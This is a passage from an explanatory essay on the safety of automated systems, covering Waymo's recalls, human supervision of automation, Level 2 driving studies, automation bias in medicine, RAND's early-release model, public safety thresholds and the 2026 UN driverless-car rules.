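Human failures follow patterns too. Drunk drivers crash mostly at night, and tired doctors make mistakes at the end of long shifts. In the January incident in Austin, five human drivers also passed the school bus, four of them while the Waymo was still waiting. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026), Waymo's chief safety officer says its cars are safer around school buses than people are, and that may well be true.

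A software fix can also reach every car in a fleet, but when one driver learns to stop for buses, other drivers don't learn it too. Waymo had updated every affected car eight weeks after the first known event, and no campaign could retrain millions of drivers that fast. If fixes work, a shared fault is temporary, unlike drunk driving, which has been a problem for as long as there have been cars.

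Updates can also spread faults. The school-bus problem was introduced to the whole fleet by an update. The first fix for a fault often wasn't enough.

| Failure | First correction | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Passing school buses | Software update, November 2025 | More incidents from January 2026; new federal investigation in November |
| Entering freeway roadworks | Restrictions, then better handling of closures, April 2026 | Seven cars entered roadworks in May; new software in June; another recall in November |
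| Driving into floodwater | Limits on where and when cars drive, April 2026 | Final fix not ready when Waymo filed the recall in May |
| Stalling in a power cut | Software that asks for less help, and messages to the whole fleet | Only another large power cut can fully test it |
| Dragging a pedestrian | Software update, November 2023 | Cruise never resumed driverless service |

The behaviour came back in both cases with enough later evidence to judge. The fixes may have worked as designed and still fallen short, because the same dangerous act can have several causes. Waymo stopped its software from driving off to yield to a bus, but that fix didn't address a remote assistant's wrong answer. Better handling of planned closures in Phoenix didn't keep cars in the Bay Area from driving between cones.

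Restricting where the cars drive is more dependable, because it doesn't require engineers to have found every cause. Waymo could take its cars off freeways immediately. Such restrictions are also costly, and outsiders can find it hard to judge whether a company needs them. *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (Axios, 2026) shows this in its account of a state hearing. Waymo told regulators that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances". At a later city hearing, it declined to say how many cars each remote assistant covers or how long the stalled cars had blocked traffic.

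A large fleet can test a fix sooner. If a fault causes one serious crash every 10 million miles, showing that a fix has reduced the rate takes about 30 million miles without another such crash. At its June pace, Waymo could drive that far in under eight weeks. RAND's hypothetical test fleet of a hundred cars would need about 16 months.

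## What happens while people and machines share the task?

Many machines that do dangerous work are used for years before they are good enough to work alone. During that time, a person supervises the machine or decides whether to take its advice, and regulators often rely on that person to catch its mistakes. But people are bad at catching rare mistakes, and they can get worse at it as the machine improves.

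### The part of the job that remains

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about people who run automated industrial plants. Engineers automate the parts of a job that they know how to automate, and the operator does the rest, which usually means watching for failures and taking over when one happens.

Taking over is difficult because skills fade without practice. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting smoothly, with few actions, while a beginner keeps overshooting. Bainbridge argued that someone who has only been watching may have become a beginner again. Operators usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, which is when they need more skill than usual. They also need to know what the process has been doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes early to learn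 this, but an emergency doesn't allow that much time, and the crew of Air France 447 had less than four and a half minutes.

People also struggle to monitor machines. Experiments have shown that even highly motivated people can't keep an effective watch for rare events for more than about half an hour. Some plants made operators write down readings to keep them alert, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Plants often install a machine because it makes better decisions than people do, so the operator may be unable to tell whether it is right.

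Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most operator training, because their operators get the least practice. The first automated plants also had operators who had learned to run them by hand, but later operators would not have that experience.

### When a better machine lets more errors through

A hypothetical machine makes one error in 1,000 cases, and its supervisor catches half of its errors. The company then replaces it with a better machine. The supervisor is now needed so seldom that they catch only a tenth of the new machine's errors.

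| | Machine's errors per million cases | Caught | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old machine | 1,000 | 50% | 500 |
| New machine, 30% fewer errors | 700 | 10% | 630 |
| New machine, 44% fewer errors | 556 | 10% | 500 |
| New machine, 80% fewer errors | 200 | 10% | 180 |

The total rises unless the new machine makes at least 44% fewer errors, or about one in 1,800 cases.

The harm from an inattentive supervisor is limited, but it can be greatest where supervision used to work well. The old supervisor missed half the errors, so a supervisor who misses all of them lets through twice the share. A new machine that makes less than half as many errors is therefore an improvement even if its supervisor catches nothing. If the old supervisor had caught 95% of errors, a supervisor who caught none would let through 20 times as large a share, and the new machine would have to make less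 than a twentieth as many errors to guarantee an improvement.

### Supervising a car

Millions of drivers now supervise machines in the way Bainbridge described. Level 2 systems steer and control speed while the driver watches the road. In *Convenience or safety system?*, Cicchino (2024) looked for a safety benefit in police records from 17 American states. The study, for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), covered Nissan Rogues from 2017 to 2019 and BMWs from 2013 to 2017.

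Cars with Level 2 systems usually also have simpler features, such as automatic braking, that act only in an emergency. Cicchino therefore compared Rogues that had both with Rogues that had only the emergency feature relevant to each type of crash.

| Crashes of Rogues with the Level 2 system | Freeways | Roads with limits of 35 mph or less |
|---|---|---|
| Hitting the vehicle ahead | 26% fewer | 43% fewer |
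| Drifting out of the lane | 25% fewer | 31% fewer |

Drivers seldom use Level 2 systems on slow roads, yet the difference there was at least as large as on freeways. Something else about these cars or their owners therefore probably explains the differences in both columns. Headlights may be part of the explanation, since the difference in lane-drifting crashes on freeways was largest in the dark. Rogues of that age had poor headlights unless the buyer paid for a better package (IIHS, 2024). The BMWs with a Level 2 system had 11% fewer lane-drifting crashes on freeways, a difference that chance could easily explain.

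The institute's sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, had earlier studied insurance claims for the same models. It found fewer claims for cars with automatic braking, but no further reduction from adding a Level 2 system. In an older analysis of Tesla's Model S, however, adding Autopilot, Tesla's original Level 2 system, reduced claims for damage to the insured car but had no other benefit, according to IIHS.

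These studies don't show that Level 2 systems cause crashes. The researchers didn't know whether the system was on at the time of a crash, and newer systems may be better. The possible benefit is also small, because only about 6% of police-reported American crashes both happen on interstate highways and are of the kinds these systems could prevent.

Automatic braking has a much better record. On freeways, Nissan Rogues with it hit the vehicle ahead about half as often as Rogues without it. The person drives and the machine monitors for the rare emergency, which reverses the roles in Bainbridge's plant. IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026) reports that such features have also reduced crashes in Mazdas, with larger benefits in cars that have several.

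Two month-long experiments suggest why supervising a car is harder. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes 29 people who drove a Volvo with a Level 2 system. They ate, groomed themselves or used electronics more often with the system on than off, and one group did so more than 30% of the time.

In the other experiment, 14 people who were new to such systems drove about 12,000 miles using Autopilot. They set off 3,858 attention warnings, or about one every three miles. Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of initial reminders rose by 26%, while the rate of escalated warnings fell by 64%. The drivers had learned to nudge the wheel in time, much as Bainbridge's operators learned to copy down numbers. Around the reminders, they also looked away from the road and took both hands off the wheel more often than before. They took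 about three seconds to respond to a reminder. A car at 65 miles per hour travels almost 290 feet in that time.

### Tesla's figures and the federal filings

Tesla's newer Level 2 system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also works on city streets. According to Motorhead, Tesla promotes it as having nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers.

Such figures may overstate the safety of Level 2 systems because drivers use them mostly on safer roads. Interstates carry 26% of American traffic but have only 10% of the crashes. A system that was no better than people and ran only on interstates would therefore seem to crash 62% less often than the average driver. Cicchino cites a 2024 study by Goodall that corrected Tesla's figures for road type and found a smaller gap in crash rates between driving with and without Autopilot than Tesla had reported.

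Road type can't explain a ninefold difference for FSD, though, because about 42% of its miles are now off highways. If FSD's highway miles are as safe as interstate miles, its mix of roads would account for about 27% fewer crashes. Tesla's figure also looks better because drivers can turn the system off when the road looks difficult, and because an alert driver prevents some of the crashes the software would have caused.

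The federal filings look much worse for Tesla. Companies must report certain crashes if a Level 2 system was on within 30 seconds of the impact. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, counts 236 Tesla crashes in July 2026, the most in any month and up from 135 in March. Four of the July crashes killed a total of seven people. In one, a Tesla in Maryland turned left across a motorcycle's path, killing both riders and a passenger in the car.

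The filings don't include mileage, so they don't show whether four fatal crashes in a month is a good or bad record. At the rate in the institute's robotaxi study, human drivers would be in four about every 180 million miles, and Teslas may have driven much more or much less than that with the system on.

Motorhead reports 950 Tesla crashes in which airbags deployed from January to September, about 2.7 times as many as a year earlier, and says crashes grew faster than miles driven. If so, a shift towards city streets explains little of the increase. The share of FSD miles driven off highways rose from 36% to 42% in about a year. Even if those miles were five times as dangerous as highway miles, the shift would raise the overall crash rate by only about 10%.

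Missing details make individual crashes hard to interpret too. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two Teslas that stopped in freeway lanes in October 2025, one in Florida and one in Arizona. Trucks hit both cars, and both drivers died. Tesla confirmed that a driver-assistance system was on but withheld its description of what happened. The software may have stopped the car for no good reason and the driver failed to step in. Or the driver may have stopped responding, and Autopilot slowed the car to a stop, as it is designed to do. The first would be a software fault, while the second would mean that stopping in the lane is a dangerous response to an unresponsive driver. Tesla has also withheld its descriptions of the four fatal crashes in July.

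To settle the dispute, researchers would need crash counts and mileage for the same vehicle models on the same kinds of road, with the system on and off. They would also have to count crashes that happen just after the driver takes over.

### Following bad advice and ignoring good advice

Doctors usually have more time than drivers to consider what a machine suggests, but they can still be too willing to follow it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion while seeing suggestions they believed came from an AI. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong in the main set of 40 mammograms.

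| Radiologists | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the grades right when the suggestion was wrong. A wrong grade doesn't always mean a missed cancer, and radiologists might be more careful with real patients, or less careful with a product that is hardly ever wrong.

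Doctors can also ignore good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues randomly assigned 50 American doctors to diagnose written cases using either GPT-4 and their usual references or the references alone. The median scores were 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 scored 92% by itself, though the researchers had written careful prompts for it and the doctors had no special training in using it. The clinical officers in Kenya also ignored much of the good advice they received.

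A later trial by the same group was more encouraging. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), 92 doctors decided how to manage patients in written cases. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it, but about the same as GPT-4 alone, so they added nothing measurable to the model's performance.

### When are two better than one?

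*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments on many kinds of task. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. In one experiment, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%.

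This could happen if a checker corrected 60% of a machine's errors but also overruled 10% of its correct answers. These would be the results for 1,000 cases.

| Machine alone | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Machine and checker together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 correct | 120 | 80 | 840 correct |
| 950 correct | 30 | 95 | 885 correct |

The checker is equally skilled and attentive in both rows. The better machine makes fewer errors for the checker to correct and gives more right answers that the checker can wrongly overrule. As a result, the checker makes the results worse once the machine errs in fewer than one case in seven. To improve on the machine that gets 950 right, the checker would have to overrule less than about 3% of its correct answers.

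Combining doctors and AI can still make sense for a hospital despite these results. If it can't let the AI work alone, the relevant comparison is with doctors alone, and the combination usually does better. Most of the experiments also gave the person the final say on every case, but there are other ways to share a task. The Swedish MASAI trial combined the AI's skill at ranking scans with the radiologists' skill at dismissing false alarms.

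### Do doctors lose their skill?

Bainbridge also predicted that people would lose skills they no longer used, and colonoscopy has provided a direct test. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor looks. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors using AI found at least one adenoma in 44.7% of patients, compared with 36.7% for doctors working without it.

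*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced it in late 2021. The centres then used AI on some days but not others. In the examinations without AI, the 19 doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

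The researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex, but the two groups may have differed in other ways. Zhou points out that the study didn't report how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination didn't change, so there was no sign that doctors missed more of the most dangerous growths.

The drop was also surprisingly fast for doctors with an average of almost 28 years' experience. A change in attention seems more likely than a loss of skill in so short a time. Zhou cites an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when AI was on. If they kept that habit on days without AI, they would miss more, but they might also recover quickly.

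A larger Norwegian trial fits this explanation. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
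|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, and neither group was clearly better or worse afterwards. The experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower after AI than before, with an interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. The Polish estimate was a 31% reduction. A lasting loss that large therefore seems unlikely, but a smaller one remains possible.

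The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI by the last phase, while the Polish doctors were still alternating between examinations with and without it. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a Japanese study closer to the Polish one in this respect, followed one centre with AI in half its examination rooms for three years. It found no decline in detection in examinations without AI. Doctors may have improved for other reasons over that time, which could hide a small loss of skill.

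These experienced doctors all learned the job without AI, so the studies can't test Bainbridge's worry about people who never learn to do a task by hand. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better examinations, but the study included only six doctors.

### Keeping a person in charge

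A rule that a person must stay in charge protects only against errors that person can notice and has time to correct. A radiologist who reads a scan before seeing the AI's opinion has a good chance of noticing a mistake, while a driver looking at a phone has very little. Regulators could require companies to measure how many of the machine's errors supervisors catch, and to measure again when the machine improves. Companies would also need to count how often supervisors overrule the machine when it is right. Such mistakes are why pilots must now normally follow their collision-avoidance system when it conflicts with a controller's instructions.

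Bainbridge suggested several remedies. If stopping is cheap and safe, the machine should shut itself down when it fails instead of handing over to a person. If a person must take over, the failure should be obvious, because an automatic system can hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it is too late to fix. Adding artificial failures to keep operators alert would be a mistake, because operators would stop trusting the system.

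Designers can also give the person something to do. Some Level 2 systems let drivers make small steering corrections without switching the system off. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* describes a survey in which owners of such cars were 40% to 48% less likely than others to say they would keep their hands off the wheel in situations that make most drivers nervous. Drivers may act differently on the road than they say they would in a survey.

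Bainbridge also recommended regular practice, either by hand or in a simulator. Practising on real cases without the machine can worsen results if the machine was helping. Based on the MASAI trial, a breast clinic that turned its AI off one day a week would probably find fewer cancers on those days. Its radiologists could instead practise on old scans with known outcomes, which would take some of their time but put no patients at risk.

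## How much better than a person must a system be before it may act alone?

Regulators have not agreed on how much better than a person a system must be. Some have let machines act alone without requiring them to outperform people, usually because the alternative was poor. American regulators judged the first eye-screening software against fixed goals rather than doctors, and an emergency landing system only has to do better than a passenger who can't fly. The right margin is harder to settle for cars, because a human driver is nearly always available and many of the people at risk never chose to ride. Most of the debate is therefore about driving.

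### The case for early release

Two RAND researchers, Kalra and Groves (2017), made the best-known case for a small margin in *The Enemy of Good*. They compared letting Americans buy automated cars that were 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until the cars were 75% or 90% safer. Waiting did not reduce deaths in the long run under any of the conditions they tried. At best the totals were similar, and at worst waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths.

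They ran 500 scenarios. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of them.

| | Early release | Waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release, compared with the average driver | 10% better | nearly perfect |
| Years until the cars do 80% of American driving | 40 | 30 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the first scenario, the cars become about 90% safer than human drivers by 2035. The researchers assumed that cars learn from the miles they drive, so a large fleet improves faster than a small test fleet.

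Kalra and Groves's *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (2017) explains that users supply their own assumptions about how fast people adopt automated cars, how safe the cars are at first and later, and how much more people will drive. The model then calculates deaths from those assumptions, so its results are not forecasts.

A simplified version of RAND's calculation shows where the extra lives saved come from. Suppose human drivers would kill 40,000 people every year, and the automated share of driving grows in a straight line to 80% over the number of years in the table. The early cars improve in a straight line too, from 10% safer than human drivers in 2020 to 90% safer in 2035. Early release saves about 840,000 lives by 2070, and waiting saves about 430,000. RAND's totals are higher, partly because it assumed that Americans would drive more, but the ratio between the two options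 is almost the same.

Only about 57,000 of the 840,000 lives are saved before 2035, while the cars are still improving. Most of the advantage over waiting comes after 2040, because by then automated cars already do 40% of the driving under early release but have only just gone on sale under the policy of waiting. The benefit of early release in this model therefore comes mostly from replacing human drivers sooner, and depends very little on how safe the first cars are.

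### What if the first cars are worse?

A regulator who allows cars that are 10% safer than human drivers has to know that they meet that standard. Showing a 10% reduction from the 2013 death rate for human drivers would take about 55 billion miles, more than any test fleet could drive. In practice, the regulator would be releasing cars that somebody believed to be slightly safer. Kalra told RAND that there was no accepted way to tell when a car had reached a given level of safety, and that this remained a critical unknown.

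In the simplified model, this mistake does relatively little harm if the cars improve on schedule. Cars that started out 20% more dangerous than human drivers but became 90% safer by 2035 would kill about 200 extra people in their first three years. After that they would save lives, and the total saved by 2070 would be only about 9,000 lower. But if the cars never improved and stayed on the road, they would cause about 190,000 extra deaths by 2070. So the case for early release depends much more on the cars improving than on how safe they are at the start.

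One of RAND's reasons to expect large improvements was that human error causes more than 90% of crashes. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, point out that this figure is loose. Investigators tend to blame the driver when they find nothing wrong with the car or the road, a crash may have several causes, and machines can make new kinds of mistakes. Kalra's husband was co-founder and president of Nuro, a company developing automated vehicles, and had worked on Google's driverless cars. RAND says neither he nor the companies influenced the research.

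Events since 2017 have cast doubt on one of the model's assumptions. Kalra and Groves wrote that waiting might cause no extra deaths if cars could improve quickly without widespread use, but they thought this implausible. Waymo's cars had 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over their first 7.1 million driverless miles, about 1/400,000 of the distance Americans drive in a year. The company had used a small fleet, supervised testing and simulation to get most of the way to RAND's "nearly perfect" level, at least for injuries on the streets it had chosen. A rule requiring an 80% reduction before mass sales would have delayed Waymo far less than RAND's second scenario suggests. But Waymo still needed permission to drive those miles without anyone at the wheel, and other companies may not learn as quickly.

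### What if a scandal stops everything?

Kalra herself doubted that the cars should go on sale as soon as they beat the average driver. She told RAND that a backlash after a crash by even a fairly safe car could halt the industry and cause "potentially the greatest loss of life over time". She thought the right threshold was probably between slightly better than average and nearly perfect.

Only a severe backlash would cancel out the benefit of releasing self-driving cars early. Suppose that, in the simplified model, a scandal in 2025 takes every self-driving car off the road, and the cars return in 2035, 90% safer than people, with adoption starting again from zero. Early release would then save about as many lives as waiting until 2040. If the halt were shorter, early release would save more lives than waiting, unless people also adopted the cars more slowly afterwards.

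Public opinion reacts to crashes. Shariff and colleagues cite American Automobile Association (AAA) polls showing that the share of Americans too afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63% in October 2017 to 73% in April 2018, after the fatal Uber crash in Tempe. They also mention physical attacks on the cars. But the Cruise scandal of 2023 mainly hurt Cruise. Waymo drove more than four times as many driverless miles in 2024 as in 2023.

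### Who gets hurt?

Even if fewer people die in total, they may not be the same people. If cars that are 10% safer replaced every human driver, 40,000 deaths a year would become 36,000. Some of the 36,000 would have died anyway, but in principle nearly all of them could be people whom a human driver would not have killed. With cars that are 90% safer, at most 4,000 people a year could be in that position, and at least 36,000 would be saved. This objection is therefore much stronger when the safety margin is small.

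Koopman gives an example in which robotaxis make their passengers perfectly safe but triple the deaths of pedestrians. The United States had 7,522 pedestrian deaths in 2022, so total road deaths would be about 22,600, well below today's roughly 40,000. Under a policy based only on the total, this would be a great success, but people who walk because they can't afford a robotaxi would have good reason to object.

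Koopman would set several minimum standards and require a system to meet all of them. A better average safety record can't make up for running red lights or putting children at greater risk. Once a system meets every standard, Koopman sees no reason to hold it back until it is perfect. Meeting them is hard to prove, because showing that a fleet is no more dangerous than human drivers near schools takes far more driving than showing that it is no more dangerous overall. And if the list of standards is long enough, almost any system would fail one.

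Defenders of early release can reply that nobody asks the future victims of human drivers for their consent either. We can't name those victims because nobody knows which deaths the cars would have prevented. The shift that Koopman worries about also hasn't appeared in Waymo's record, where pedestrian injuries fell even more than injuries overall.

More driving could also cancel out a small safety improvement. If cheap rides led people to travel 15% more miles, cars that were 10% safer per mile would raise total deaths by 3.5%. RAND's model lets users include this effect. Koopman would count deaths per person rather than per mile, which would also capture the added risk when robotaxis take passengers from safer buses and trains. A reader replied under the essay that trips people couldn't otherwise make have value too.

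### What the public says it wants

Surveys suggest that most people want much more than a 10% improvement. *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?* (Liu, Yang and Xu, 2019) surveyed 499 people in China, and *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers* (Liu, Wang and Vincent) surveyed 549 in South Korea. The researchers randomly assigned each person to consider either human-driven or self-driving cars. Participants then rated a series of risks, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people, from "never accept" to "fully accept", so they did not have to name a number themselves.

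Fewer people accept a risk as it becomes more frequent. The researchers fitted a curve to this relationship for each kind of car, then compared the risks that the same share of people would accept. The table shows how many times safer self-driving cars had to be, averaged over different levels of acceptance.

| Harm | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to property | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Injury | 4.0 | 2.4 |
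| Death | 5.5 | 4.7 |

The researchers summarise the result for deaths as a demand that self-driving cars be four to five times as safe, which means 75% to 80% fewer deaths. But that is relative to the risk people said they would accept from human drivers, which is much lower than the actual risk on the roads. Half of the South Koreans would accept one death a year per 100,000 people from human drivers and about one per 450,000 from self-driving cars. The actual rate on the country's roads was about one per 12,000. Taken literally, their answers mean that self-driving cars should be 38 times as safe as the country's traffic, and the same calculation for China gives 376 times. These people presumably still used the roads, so their answers are a poor guide to the risk they will tolerate.

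Shariff and colleagues asked more directly in a survey of 1,745 Americans. Half of the participants said how much safer than the average human driver a self-driving taxi would have to be before they would ride in it. The other half answered the same question about a human driver working for a ride-sharing company. The researchers explained that a car 10% safer would avoid 10% of the average driver's accidents. Only 11% of those asked about self-driving taxis said they would ride in one that was 10% safer.

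Both halves of the sample thought highly of their own driving. When they were asked what share of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did, the typical answer was 66%. Most drivers can be better than average, so this answer is less absurd than it sounds. A second survey avoided this ambiguity by asking 896 Americans what share of drivers they were safer than. The median answer was 76%, when in a representative sample it should have been about 50%.

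People who rated their own driving more highly also wanted self-driving cars to be safer. That would make sense if their ratings were right, since a careful driver gives up some safety by switching to a car that is only 10% safer than average. The MIT Press Reader's *Who's Afraid of Driverless Cars?* points out that if only 2% of drivers think they are below average, only 2% will want a car that is slightly better than average.

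This explanation was incomplete. In a third study, of 1,925 online workers, the researchers told half of them that people tend to overrate themselves. Those participants rated their own driving lower, at the 61st percentile on average instead of the 73rd, and became less demanding of human taxi drivers but not measurably less demanding of self-driving cars. Across the whole study, people wanted a human taxi driver to be safer than 68% of drivers and a self-driving car to be safer than 79%. In the invented group of 100 drivers described earlier, someone at the 79th percentile is a careful driver, with 60% fewer crashes than average.

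So people seem to distrust the machine as well as overrate themselves. When Liu and colleagues told 292 Chinese students that a taxi driver or a self-driving car was exactly as safe as the average driver, the students found the car's risk less acceptable. Lower trust, not fear, accounted for the difference. But the students answered all the questions at the same time, so the study can't prove that distrust was the cause.

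All these surveys were about imaginary cars. More recent polls mostly measure fear rather than how safe people require the cars to be. Koopman cites an AAA survey from early 2025 in which most people still feared for their safety in self-driving cars, and says such concerns persisted into 2026. Yet enough people were using Waymo by then for its cars to drive more than 4 million miles a week. Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes makes it five to six times as safe as human drivers on that measure, which would satisfy the average demand in both of Liu's countries. Waymo has not yet shown that it reduces deaths by as much.

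Asking who would ride in a robotaxi is also different from asking what a regulator should allow, because people who distrust robotaxis can refuse to ride in one but can't avoid sharing the road with them.

### The UN rules

On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for driverless cars. The rules require an automated driving system to pose no unreasonable risk and to drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver" (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, 2026). This is a higher standard than the average driver, but it doesn't include a numerical threshold.

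The forum adopted two texts with similar technical content. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that one is a regulation for places such as the European Union, Japan and South Korea, where an authority must approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. It binds the countries that apply it, and they accept each other's approvals. The other is a template for a wider group of countries, including the United States, China and Canada, which each decide what to put into their own law. Both texts cover driverless cars and Level 3 cars, whose drivers may stop watching the road.

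The regulation isn't in force yet. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives governments six months to object, and the regulation fails only if more than a fifth of the countries in the agreement do so. It could therefore take effect at the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave a shorter estimate of about a month.

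To win approval, a manufacturer must present a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. For example, a company might claim that its car can avoid pedestrians at night. It would support this with track tests, simulations and road data, and argue that together they cover the conditions the car will meet. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the other main requirements in the draft. The company must manage safety throughout the vehicle's life, undergo regular internal and external audits, and show that its simulations are credible. After release, it must monitor the cars, report safety problems to the authorities and keep recorded driving data that investigators can read.

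The draft also sets rules for behaviour, such as "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". It sets no crash rate or other numerical pass mark. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass/fail criteria.

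This suits a technology whose most important failures are too rare to measure before release, but it leaves a lot to judgment. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes draft guidance under which each manufacturer explains how it has defined a competent and careful driver. The manufacturer may compare its system with a reference driver or set out how such a driver should behave, and the guidance does not presume that either method is better. The choice could matter a great deal, because a reference driver who only reacts once a child has run into the road would not show whether the car should already have slowed down near the school. A behavioural rule could cover that, but only if someone thinks of it in advance.

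A system could also meet one part of the UN standard and fail the other. Koopman imagines a city full of automated cars that all drive like an ordinary 18-year-old. They have no defect that a regulator could order a company to fix, so they might count as free from unreasonable risk. But the roads could become more dangerous, because today most drivers are older and often make up for the mistakes of the young. The careful-driver requirement should exclude such cars, as long as the authorities check it with real crash data and don't just accept the company's argument.

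### Britain, the United States and China

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also uses the careful and competent driver as its standard. It requires ministers to publish safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as such drivers, and to make Britain's roads safer with the vehicles than without them. A fleet could meet the first aim but fail the second, for instance by adding a lot of traffic. The government began collecting evidence for the principles in 2025. The following year, Britain proposed wording for the UN guidance that would have manufacturers explain how they apply the standard and take national differences into account, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026).

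As of May 2026, the United States had no federal safety rule written for automated driving, according to Inside Global Tech. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the general safety standards, and regulators step in if a defect appears. Those standards must be specific and objective, so a flexible safety case is hard to fit into them. Many also date from when every car had a driver, and a January notice in the Federal Register (2026) says that some suit the technology of the 1970s or 1980s. Companies with unusual designs can ask for an exemption, and AAMVA's *2026 Federal Rules & Regulation* (2026) lists one for Zoox.

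American states issue their own permits, as California did for Cruise. The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in Congress in February 2026, aims to replace the state-by-state rules with a federal framework. The UN template won't create that framework by itself. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each country in the agreement should start a process to adopt some or all of the text, or explain in writing why it can't. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into law, but expects it to influence what American regulators consider good evidence.

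China also receives the template. Its representative told UN delegates in January that China's national regulation builds on the draft and adds more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

### Approval first, or permission that widens?

Regulators can demand the evidence before anyone uses a system, or they can let a few people use it and allow more as the evidence comes in. Type approval is closer to the first approach, while Waymo's expansion from city to city and Utah's prescription pilots are closer to the second. The UN rules combine the two by requiring approval first and monitoring afterwards.

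Requiring approval before release is difficult because much of the evidence doesn't exist yet. Even if a car causes 80% fewer deaths than human drivers, showing this takes about 590 million miles of driving. An authority that insisted on such proof before release would shut out every new company. An authority that doesn't has to trust arguments, simulations and company documents, and its approval may give the public more confidence than the evidence justifies. Countries that accept each other's approvals also depend on the least careful authority among them. And if every software update needs a new approval, repairs will reach the cars slowly.

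Manhattan Institute's *Why We Need Self-Driving Technology and How We Can Get It Faster* goes further in the other direction, recommending that the federal government "address problems as they arise, rather than before". This gets self-driving cars on the road quickly, but the first people to encounter each problem bear the harm it causes.

Widening permission in stages limits that harm. The table shows how many crashes human drivers would have in each of three stages, at the rates Waymo uses for injuries and serious crashes. The last column uses the Insurance Institute's rate of 2.2 involvements in fatal crashes per 100 million miles. This is higher than the national death rate partly because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash.

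| Miles driven in the stage | Injury crashes | Crashes with a serious injury or death | Involvements in fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 19 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 50 million | 189 | 11 | 1 |
| 500 million | 1,900 | 107 | 11 |

A car twice as dangerous as human drivers would have about 38 injury crashes in the first stage, and a car 80% safer would have about 4. The regulator could easily tell them apart and stop the dangerous one after about 19 more crashes than human drivers would have had. The second stage would give a good measure of serious crashes, and the third of fatal crashes. This plan would be slow to catch a car that avoids ordinary crashes but occasionally kills someone in a way human drivers wouldn't. Such a car could pass the first stage, and perhaps the second, and drive hundreds of millions of miles before the deaths stood out. Companies also have an interest in expanding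 before the evidence supports it, and a city that relies on robotaxis will find it harder to ban them.

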